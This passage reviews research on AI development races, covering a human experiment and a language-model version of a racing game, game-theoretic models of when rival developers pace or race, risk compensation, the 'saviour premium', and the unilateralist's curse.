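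The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, a player one step behind had odds of moving unsafely about a third higher, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just moved unsafely, the pattern leaned the other way, with those further ahead more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and caution that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

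The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to move unsafely that real developers lack. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the extra income at no risk. A company in second place has no such protection if its own system causes a disaster. In the 90 percent group, losing could be better than tying. If both players moved unsafely for nine rounds, each could expect only 6.8 units, while a player who moved safely once and then unsafely would stay half a step behind and keep 16.6.

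Fernández Domingos and Han simulated their game with players who reliably imitate success. Nearly all moves were unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 or 60 percent, and nearly all were safe when it was 90 percent. The real people who played the game showed no such switch. The simulation came close to their behaviour only after the researchers made imitation weak and had the simulated players often try strategies at random.

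### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were relatively cautious, at 22 and 33 percent.

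The models also responded differently to danger. The table shows the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk, for people (after the first round) and for five of the models.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
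| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, with almost entirely unsafe moves at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest.

GPT-5.4-nano seems to have chosen its moves differently from people, although its results in the table are similar to theirs. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in these predictions for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People's play also varied much more. When a second program sorted the games into eleven common patterns, people's games fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two.

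The models' play depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk had made almost no difference, so a model prompted this way is a poor substitute for a cautious or daring person.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made 16, 27 and 22 percent of its moves unsafely, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano made 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady increase that the imitation model might suggest. But each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

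In these larger races, falling behind seemed to make GPT-5-nano take more risks. It moved unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When it was told to love risk, the order reversed, with unsafe moves 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the most reckless players end up there. The same problem affects the human results, where winners had made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers.

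It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, its choices depended partly on which of two arbitrary letters stood for the safe move. A model can therefore make believable moves without understanding how they change the race.

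### From a £5 bonus to an AI laboratory

Han co-authored all four studies, so they share many assumptions. The experiment showed that people will often take a risk they can see, even when it falls only on themselves. It can't show how much of this risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. To find out, researchers would need a group that played alone for the same rewards.

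The stakes were also tiny. Someone who gambles with a £2 prize might be more careful with a company or a country, although the reward for winning would be larger too. In a company, managers, lawyers and investors may restrain a reckless colleague or push a cautious one. Players in the experiment could not talk, make promises or agree to stop.

Role-playing exercises can include more of this, but they provide looser evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes races in Intelligence Rising, a game dating from 2018. One of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and the paper's insights come from questioning the game's three senior facilitators. Such a game can suggest how a race might start, but it can't be used to estimate how often races would start.

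Players in the experiment saw their exact risk after every round. AI developers have no such figure, and they disagree widely about the danger. Because the players had no room to disagree about the risk, the experiment can't show whether people who trust their own precautions race more or less than people who don't.

The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this rule to isolate each person's own incentives, but it removes the shared hazard that makes AI races worrying. People might take more care if their recklessness could ruin a stranger, or less if they expected the stranger's recklessness to ruin them anyway.

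## Does a greater shared danger stop a race?

During the Cold War, the fear of nuclear war helped to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. Many people expect the fear of catastrophe to restrain AI developers in the same way. Researchers who have modelled the question disagree, even when they assume that all the competitors hold the same view of how dangerous the technology is. In some models, competitors slow down once the danger is great enough, while in others they race however bad the disaster would be. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the danger falls when one competitor holds back, and whether the others hold back too.

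### When two firms would rather pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 and sets a safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Pausing removes the risk only once safety research has caught up.

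If a firm develops at full speed, its own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, while a rival at full speed shrinks that profit at a lower rate, β. When both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. When both pace, moving exactly in step with safety research, it grows at only *g* times that rate, but there is no danger. Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth, and racing together costs it λ, the rate at which disasters strike. Both firms do better by pacing if

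λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Fudenberg and Koh value each choice by discounting future profit at a rate *r*. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), and racing together is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

In one example, safety research moves at half speed (*g* = 0.5), α is 2, β is 1 and the discount rate *r* is 3. The danger grows as the firms move further above the threshold, but it affects the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would, which keeps the arithmetic simple. That constant hazard means a 59 percent chance of disaster in one period of racing. Pacing together is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing together is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345. These figures are illustrative. At this discount rate, a firm values profit a full period away at only 5 percent of profit today, so a period must stand for many years.

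### Why the race can go on anyway

In this example, both firms would earn more if they both paced, yet mutual racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that slows down alone loses more growth than one that slows down together with its rival, because the rival's progress still reduces its profit. The loss from slowing down alone is (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example, compared with 0.5 when both slow down. Avoiding a hazard of 0.9 justifies the smaller loss but not the larger one.

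A firm that slows down alone also makes nobody safer unless it is ahead. If it is level with a racing rival, the rival will cross the threshold anyway.

Suppose one firm has just reached the threshold and its rival is 0.1 units behind. The leader can slow to half speed and stay safe while the rival catches up, which takes a fifth of a period. If the rival then keeps racing and the former leader joins in, slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370. The danger is the same in both cases, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

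The model therefore has three regions. With the other numbers unchanged, the boundaries are at hazards of 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a period of racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

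When the hazard is above 1, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, firms will race if they expect each other to, although both would prefer to pace.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because firms then give up less growth by keeping in step with that research. If *g* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would be 0.1 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, so firms that care about more than profit would pace at lower levels of danger.

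Even a great danger may not stop firms that have already raced too far past the threshold. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two equal firms will pause to let safety research catch up only if they have been racing beyond the threshold for less than about an eighth of a period. After that, the pause would take so long that they prefer to carry on, because they would give up growth while still facing the danger. Firms that would have stayed at the threshold if warned in time could therefore keep racing if the warning arrives late.

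### When firms can hide their progress

Pacing lasts in this model because each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up, and races in response. A firm that speeds up therefore gains no lead and ends up with the value of mutual racing, 0.345, instead of 0.40 for pacing.

AI companies can often work on a system for months before outsiders see it. In another version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its progress for a fixed time, until it deploys a system. This creates a detection lag, the time between when a firm changes its conduct and when its rival learns of it. A firm that cheats can use this lag to build a lead that its rival will never close.

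Greater danger makes pacing less vulnerable to secrecy. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a developer gains by cheating if the lag is longer than 0.61 of a period at a constant hazard of 0.9, or 0.09 of a period at a hazard of 0.6. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can survive a lag of any length, while below 0.5 it can't last however short the lag is. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of danger in this version, though Fudenberg and Koh use a looser test here that doesn't require every threat to be credible.

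They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. Their separate paper *Racing to Ruin* examines more closely how quickly competitors need to detect each other's moves.

In this version, a hidden system is harmless until a firm deploys it. If an undeployed system could also cause a disaster, a firm racing in secret would face that danger before it earned anything, so it would be less tempted to cheat. But if it did cheat, it would endanger its rival without the rival knowing.

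### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that no disaster is bad enough to stop a race once it is under way. In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment and, if the AGI is safe, takes the whole prize. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

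For example, suppose the prize is worth 40, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 200. A state that deploys first expects 80 percent of 40, minus 10, minus 20 percent of 200, which comes to −18. If its rival deploys first, the state expects −40, from the risk of catastrophe alone. Deploying first is therefore better by 22, even though the state still expects a loss.

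If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, deploying first brings −178 and letting the rival go first brings −200. The greater danger makes both outcomes worse by the same amount, so the difference is still 22.

Let π be the chance that AGI is safe, *V* the prize, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. The leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. The difference is π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Each state therefore prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I*/π, or 12.5 in the example. A state with no rival would deploy only if *V* were above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which is 62.5 when *D* is 200 and 262.5 when *D* is 1,000.

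Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states inside it deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse catastrophe widens the region. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race. The disaster term cancels exactly only if the AGI would be equally dangerous whoever deployed it. A state that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's would therefore have another reason to go first.

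Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive if its rival can retaliate and neither wants to strike first. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −40 or −200, so *D* still affects the choice between striking and waiting. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 62.5 or 262.5. People who expect AI developers to behave like the nuclear powers are therefore assuming that a developer who waits escapes the disaster.

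### What changes when one side waits

In Tan's model, if a state waits, its rival deploys immediately, with the same 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival would use the extra time to take more care, reducing the chance to 10 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, waiting is worth −20, still slightly worse than the −18 from going first. If the loss is 1,000, waiting is worth −100 and going first is worth −178. Under this assumption, greater danger deters a state from deploying, because one side's restraint lowers the risk for both.

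The difference is larger if the rival waits too. Suppose both states wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to 5 percent, and each then has an even chance of going first. A safe prize would bring 28 on average after costs, so each state expects half of that, minus 5 percent of the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs 200, each expects 4, compared with −18 from deploying immediately. Waiting together is better whenever a catastrophe would cost more than about 53.

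A shared wait could still collapse. A state that deployed just before the wait ended would take the whole prize at almost the same risk, raising its expected payoff from 4 to 18. Its rival, foreseeing this, would want to deploy slightly earlier still, and repeating this reasoning can eliminate the wait entirely. Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids this problem because firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. A short head start brings only a little extra profit, and the other firm can respond before the lead grows. The two models therefore differ partly in whether a small lead could bring an advantage that a rival can never undo, which is also unsettled for AGI.

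Tan proposes sharing the prize to make going first less attractive. If the loser were guaranteed a large enough share of the benefits of safe AGI, both states could wait as long as was best for them jointly. In the example, the share would have to be 44 percent if the harm from a catastrophe were 200, and 49 percent if it were 1,000. Alternatively, each state could put down a deposit that it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the harm the catastrophe would do to each state, and Tan concedes that nobody could afford this if the catastrophe were global ruin.

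### Restraint before the race begins

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that danger can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the first-mover advantage is greater than the perceived loss from accelerating, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived loss is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A worse disaster produced the same change, from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in the first section's tables.

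Tan replies that this applies only before a race begins, because once it is under way, a state has to assume that its rival is already accelerating. But a rival that is accelerating can still slow down if it sees a reason to. Tan's argument holds only if the rival would not respond to restraint, and a race can be well under way before anyone knows whether it would.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so countries that cooperate in their model agree on a safer race rather than a lasting ban.

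### How bad a disaster would have to be

The first section's tables use the formula from Roussel and colleagues, with a safe win worth 100 points. In those tables, two equally capable states have a reason to pace together once a disaster means a loss of more than 150 points. Under the same formula, a state would pace even against a racing rival if a disaster meant a loss of more than 750 points. Between those two figures, both states pacing and both states racing are equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

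The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 10 to 31 percent by racing while the leader paces.

| What the states do | Cost of a disaster, equal states | Cost of a disaster, leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 150 | Below 70 |
| Leader paces and laggard races | Never | 70 to 350 |
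| Both race or both pace | 150 to 750 | Never |
| Both pace | Above 750 | Above 350 |

A leader this far ahead can be careful even when the danger is fairly low, but its caution gives the laggard an opening. The danger has to be much greater before the laggard also stops. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". A government that sees the leading state slow down can't assume that the others will follow, even if they all agree about the risk.

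The upper limit of 750 points depends on what holding back means. When one of two equal states paces and the other races, the pacing state still wins one time in five, and always safely. This lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to 12 percent, which justifies the lower chance of winning if a disaster would be bad enough. If holding back meant stopping completely, a state that stopped while its rival raced could never win. The chance of disaster would stay at 15 percent, so the severity of a disaster would give the state no reason to stop, just as it drops out of the calculation for Tan.

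Roussel and colleagues present their model as an argument for a moratorium on superintelligence. The model gives some support to a joint halt, but much less to one state halting alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It points out that the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, in September 2025, about a month before public figures called for a ban. That is a serious objection to halting alone, but a joint moratorium would bind China too.

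Roussel and colleagues think a joint halt is becoming more likely because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in a later poll 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of government AI safety institutes. But Tan observes that America and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction.

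Neither set of facts settles whether a greater shared danger stops a race. Polls and petitions do not show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Governments may have sped up because they did not believe the warnings, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act if they believed them.

### If the rival will race anyway

Many advocates of racing believe that restraint would achieve nothing. One of them, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes that the winner takes all and that "there is no pause button". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for it more carefully. The argument is that if a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever anyone else does, so joining the race adds only a little danger while greatly reducing the chance that the rival will dominate the world. Tan's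 cancellation argument makes the same point using algebra.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state can be certain its rival will race no matter what, because its own choice affects what the rival does. If it races, it may convince the rival that it has to race too, and so bring about the contest it feared. Holding back makes a race less likely, and a state that does so can also offer a treaty or threaten sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

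When a state is unsure whether its rival will hold back, greater danger reduces the trust it needs before it is willing to wait. In the example based on Tan's model, if a catastrophe means a loss of 200, a state that deploys first has an expected payoff of −18. If it waits, it expects 4 when the rival also waits and −40 when the rival goes ahead, so waiting is better if there is more than a 50 percent chance that the rival will wait. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a chance of about 13 percent is enough. But this works only if both states can keep waiting to the end, and a state that waits loses the prize if it is wrong about its rival.

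Racing may also create dangers that would not exist if only one side raced. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. They conclude that a race for it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the technology, and damage to liberal democracy. If a state adds to these dangers by joining the race, it can't assume it would face them to the same degree by staying out.

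The best remaining argument for speed is that safety research may depend on advanced AI. Researchers may need to study advanced systems, because methods that work on weaker AI may fail on stronger AI. Advanced systems might also do much of the research themselves. If so, developers who slow down to give safety research more time also slow that research.

This challenges Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing would no longer be better than racing together if slower development cut the speed of safety research from 0.5 to below 0.1. A smaller drop would reduce pacing's advantage but not eliminate it.

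Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more powerful one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a developer that the race keeps from stopping. And technical research alone can't solve every problem, such as keeping AGI out of the hands of a dictator or stopping a state that fears defeat from starting a war. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time to agree on, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up.

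These are good reasons to expect extra time to help, but they do not show how much safer a slower developer would be. Nobody has measured how much safety research depends on having the most advanced systems, so developers who agree about today's danger could still disagree about whether a year's delay would reduce that danger.

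## Does a developer's confidence in its own safety reduce racing?

The models in the last section mostly assume that all competitors agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree, and each may trust its own safety work more than its rivals'. Most of the theory suggests that this trust increases racing, even though a developer with good safety methods seems to have little need to cut corners. A developer that expects its system to be safe has less to lose by hurrying. Confidence reduces racing mainly when the developer also trusts its rival's system, or when it trusts only systems that it builds slowly.

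### Four beliefs behind "confidence"

Whether a developer races or holds back depends on how likely it thinks its own system is to be safe, how likely it thinks its rival's is, how much safety it thinks extra care would add, and how well it could tolerate a rival's safe victory (the opposite of enmity). People often discuss a developer's confidence without saying which of these beliefs they mean.

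A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. The developer has a 50 percent chance of finishing first if it races and a 20 percent chance if it holds back, and its rival races either way. The developer scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity toward the rival if the rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose a developer with an enmity of 0.5 thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe if it races and 95 percent likely if it takes more care, while its rival's is only 60 percent likely to be safe. If it races, it expects 0.45 from its own possible win (half of 0.9) and 0.15 from its rival's (half of 0.6, times 0.5), for a total of 0.60. If it holds back, it expects 0.19 from its own possible win (a fifth of 0.95) and 0.24 from its rival's (four fifths of 0.6, times 0.5), for a total of 0.43, which is 0.17 less than if it races.

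The table compares this developer with three others.

| What the developer believes | Own safety: racing / with care | Rival's safety | Enmity | Score if it races | Score if it holds back | Advantage of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own system is very safe | 90% / 95% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 | +0.17 |
| Its own system is unsafe without care | 30% / 80% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
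| Both systems are very safe | 90% / 95% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.55 | +0.125 |
| Both are very safe, and losing is tolerable | 90% / 95% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.838 | +0.017 |

If *s* is the developer's own safety when it races, *g* the safety that care would add, *r* the rival's safety and *e* the enmity, the advantage of racing is

0.3 × (*s* − *r*(1 − *e*)) − 0.2*g*.

Holding back lowers the developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. In those cases its rival wins instead, and the developer loses the difference in value between its own win and its rival's. Holding back also makes the developer's system safer, but this helps only in the 20 percent of cases where it still finishes first.

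The developer therefore has more reason to race if it is confident that its own system is safe, and less if it is confident that its rival's system is safe. The safety of the rival's system matters less when enmity is high, because the developer then gains little from the rival's success even if nothing goes wrong.

Compared with the developer in the first row, the one in the second thinks its hurried system is much more dangerous, which accounts for 0.18 of the 0.27 difference between them. It also thinks care would help much more, which accounts for the other 0.09. These beliefs tend to go together, since a developer that is already 90 percent sure its hurried system is safe can't expect care to add more than 10 percentage points.

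But a developer can be confident only in its careful work. Suppose it thinks its system is 95 percent likely to be safe with care and 50 percent likely without, and everything else is as in the first row. It then expects a payoff of 0.43 from holding back and 0.40 from racing, so it holds back. If asked, this developer and the one in the first row would both say they can build safe AI.

Pessimism does not always lead to restraint either. If a developer thinks that both systems have only a 30 percent chance of being safe and that taking more care would not raise that chance, racing is still better by 0.045, because the developer would rather have the small chance of success for itself. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related effect among firms that agree about the danger. In its main model, greater danger shortens the race, but it can prolong the race if the danger continues after firms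 stop developing, because the firms then have less left to lose.

The illustration leaves out how the rival would respond, and the chances of winning it uses are arbitrary. If holding back barely reduced the developer's chance of finishing first, even a confident developer would have little reason to race.

### When safer technology invites bigger risks

Drivers may respond to safer cars by driving faster. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset recent safety improvements in this way. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, cites his work and studies of NASCAR drivers, where the evidence of a large effect is apparently especially strong. It then raises the question of whether an AI laboratory would respond to greater safety in the same way, even without a rival.

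In the essay's model, people outside the laboratory do the safety work, and the laboratory decides how capable a system to deploy. The chance that everyone survives is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is the level of capability and *S* is the amount of safety work. Each extra unit of capability lowers that chance by the same proportion, and more safety work makes the proportion smaller. Survival is worth *C* + *k* to the laboratory, where *k* is the value of a world without AI, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The laboratory's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI if *S* is less than *k*.

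With *k* set at 1, the model gives these results. The last column adds a limit on capability of 3 units.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

Without the limit, every increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With one unit of safety work, the laboratory would rather have no AI, so there is no risk of catastrophe. More safety work makes AI worth deploying, and further increases make more powerful AI worth deploying. By its own standards, the laboratory is right to accept the extra danger, because the greater value of the AI outweighs it.

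Aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer planes would crash than do today. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight safer, because passengers gain very little from reckless flying. In the last column, danger likewise rises until the laboratory reaches the limit and then falls. How much safety work helps therefore depends on whether developers still have much to gain from more powerful systems, as they probably do in AI.

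Mistaken confidence increases the danger. Suppose there are two units of safety work, but the laboratory believes there are four. It then deploys three units of capability instead of one, which lowers the chance of survival from 61 percent to 22 percent.

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety improvements to build more capable systems. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer AI systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, describes a hypothetical discovery that lets companies make many AI systems safe at little cost. Every company learns about it, yet a few years later their systems are as risky as before. Each company could have made its system safer while keeping it equally capable, but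 used the discovery to build a more powerful one because its rivals were doing the same.

The exception is a company that already builds the most capable system it can. It cannot practically turn extra safety into extra performance, so all of the improvement goes into lowering the risk. Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Companies that had been holding back for fear of an accident are the most likely to respond to a small improvement by taking more risk.

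Modeling Cooperation thinks it "highly unlikely" in practice that a safety improvement would raise the total risk. In its version of the model, that happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and the winner is determined in a particular way. It is easier for a model to show developers racing faster and losing part of the safety benefit. In Gan's model of three laboratories, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept to the same speed. But they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

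Gan's figures are only illustrative, and drivers are a weak guide to AI companies. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible case in AI. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes them more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The essay leaves open whether the effect is large or small.

Risk compensation is mainly an argument about speed and power. A company can take more risk by increasing either one, without dropping any precaution. Gan's laboratories, for example, keep the same share of their computing power for safety throughout, and take more risk only by going faster.

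### "Better us than them"

A developer may also race because it considers its rival careless. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the developer's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of avoiding one.

The previous section's example had a prize of 40, a deployment cost of 10 and a catastrophe in which each state would lose 200. When each state's AGI had a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, going first was 22 better than letting the rival go first. Now suppose one state still puts its own risk at 20 percent but its rival's at 30 percent. Letting the rival go first becomes 20 worse, so the advantage of going first rises to 42. The state would deploy AGI even if the prize were worth nothing, since it would expect −50 from going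 first and −60 from waiting.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect who wants to go first when the two systems are equally dangerous, but when a developer believes its own system is safer, a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to go first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 200, the saviour premium rises from 20 to 100. The people most afraid of AI can therefore be the most determined to build it, as long as they trust themselves more than they trust their competitors. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

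The argument is sound only if winning prevents the rival's system from causing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's own system has a 10 percent chance of causing one and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. If the developer wins and the rival gives up, the risk is 10 percent instead of 40. But if the rival finishes a year later anyway, and the first system does nothing to make the second one safer, the combined risk is 46 percent. A company cannot make its competitors stop. It might influence them by setting an example, informing lawmakers or publishing its research, but those benefits are harder to estimate than a drop in risk from 40 to 10 percent.

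A developer can also make the mistake of comparing its rival's system with the one it would build carefully, even though it would be racing. The developer that trusted only its careful work expected its system to be 95 percent safe with care and 50 percent safe if it raced, and its rival's to be 60 percent safe. It could truthfully say that the world would be better off if it finished first with care, but if it raced to finish first, its system would be more dangerous than its rival's. A good safety record that a company built under little pressure is weak evidence of how it would behave in a close race.

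Each side can believe that it is the more careful one, although they can't both be right. Even a developer that is right can seek an agreement that binds both sides, instead of winning or letting its rival win. The saviour premium doesn't show whether such an agreement would be better than winning.

This argument is mainly a reason not to stop while others continue. A developer that accepts it can run every test it thinks necessary, provided it stays near the front. But if a less careful rival sets the pace, the developer must either fall behind or give up some of the precautions that justified its being in the race.

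### Why the most optimistic developer may decide for everyone

Even if confidence had no effect on how a typical developer behaves, the developers who go ahead with a dangerous project would tend to be the most confident ones. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which any one of several people can act for the whole group. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who expected "little harm" for rabbits to overrun much of the country.

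In their model, everybody wants the common good and nobody is biased. Each person estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. If *p* is that probability and there are *N* people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

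| People able to act alone | Chance that someone starts the harmful project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The group's average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the highest estimate, which decides what happens, drifts further above the truth.

AI researchers disagree enough about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI for this to matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. If five of these researchers were picked at random, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one had answered 5 percent or less. The heads of AI companies may be more optimistic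 than a random sample of researchers, since people who expect a catastrophe have a reason to avoid the job.

Tan describes the saviour premium as an example of the unilateralist's curse, but the two work differently. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. In their model, the project goes ahead if one party overestimates that value by enough, even if nobody feels superior to the others or wants to win.

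The same problem affects agreements to stop. If a pause needs every developer's consent, the one that sees the least danger can block it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that treaties that every party must ratify have this weakness, and so does the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a decision.

One remedy is for each person to demand a margin of safety before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin when good and bad projects are equally common. With four people, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be above 1. The chance that someone starts the harmful project in the example then falls from 50 to 9 percent, while a project with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time. But this works only if everybody applies the rule, including the most optimistic person, who is least likely to see the need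 for it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often solve the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. Society benefits from inventors who ignore the majority, as long as something stops the harmful inventions. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme dangers, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three.

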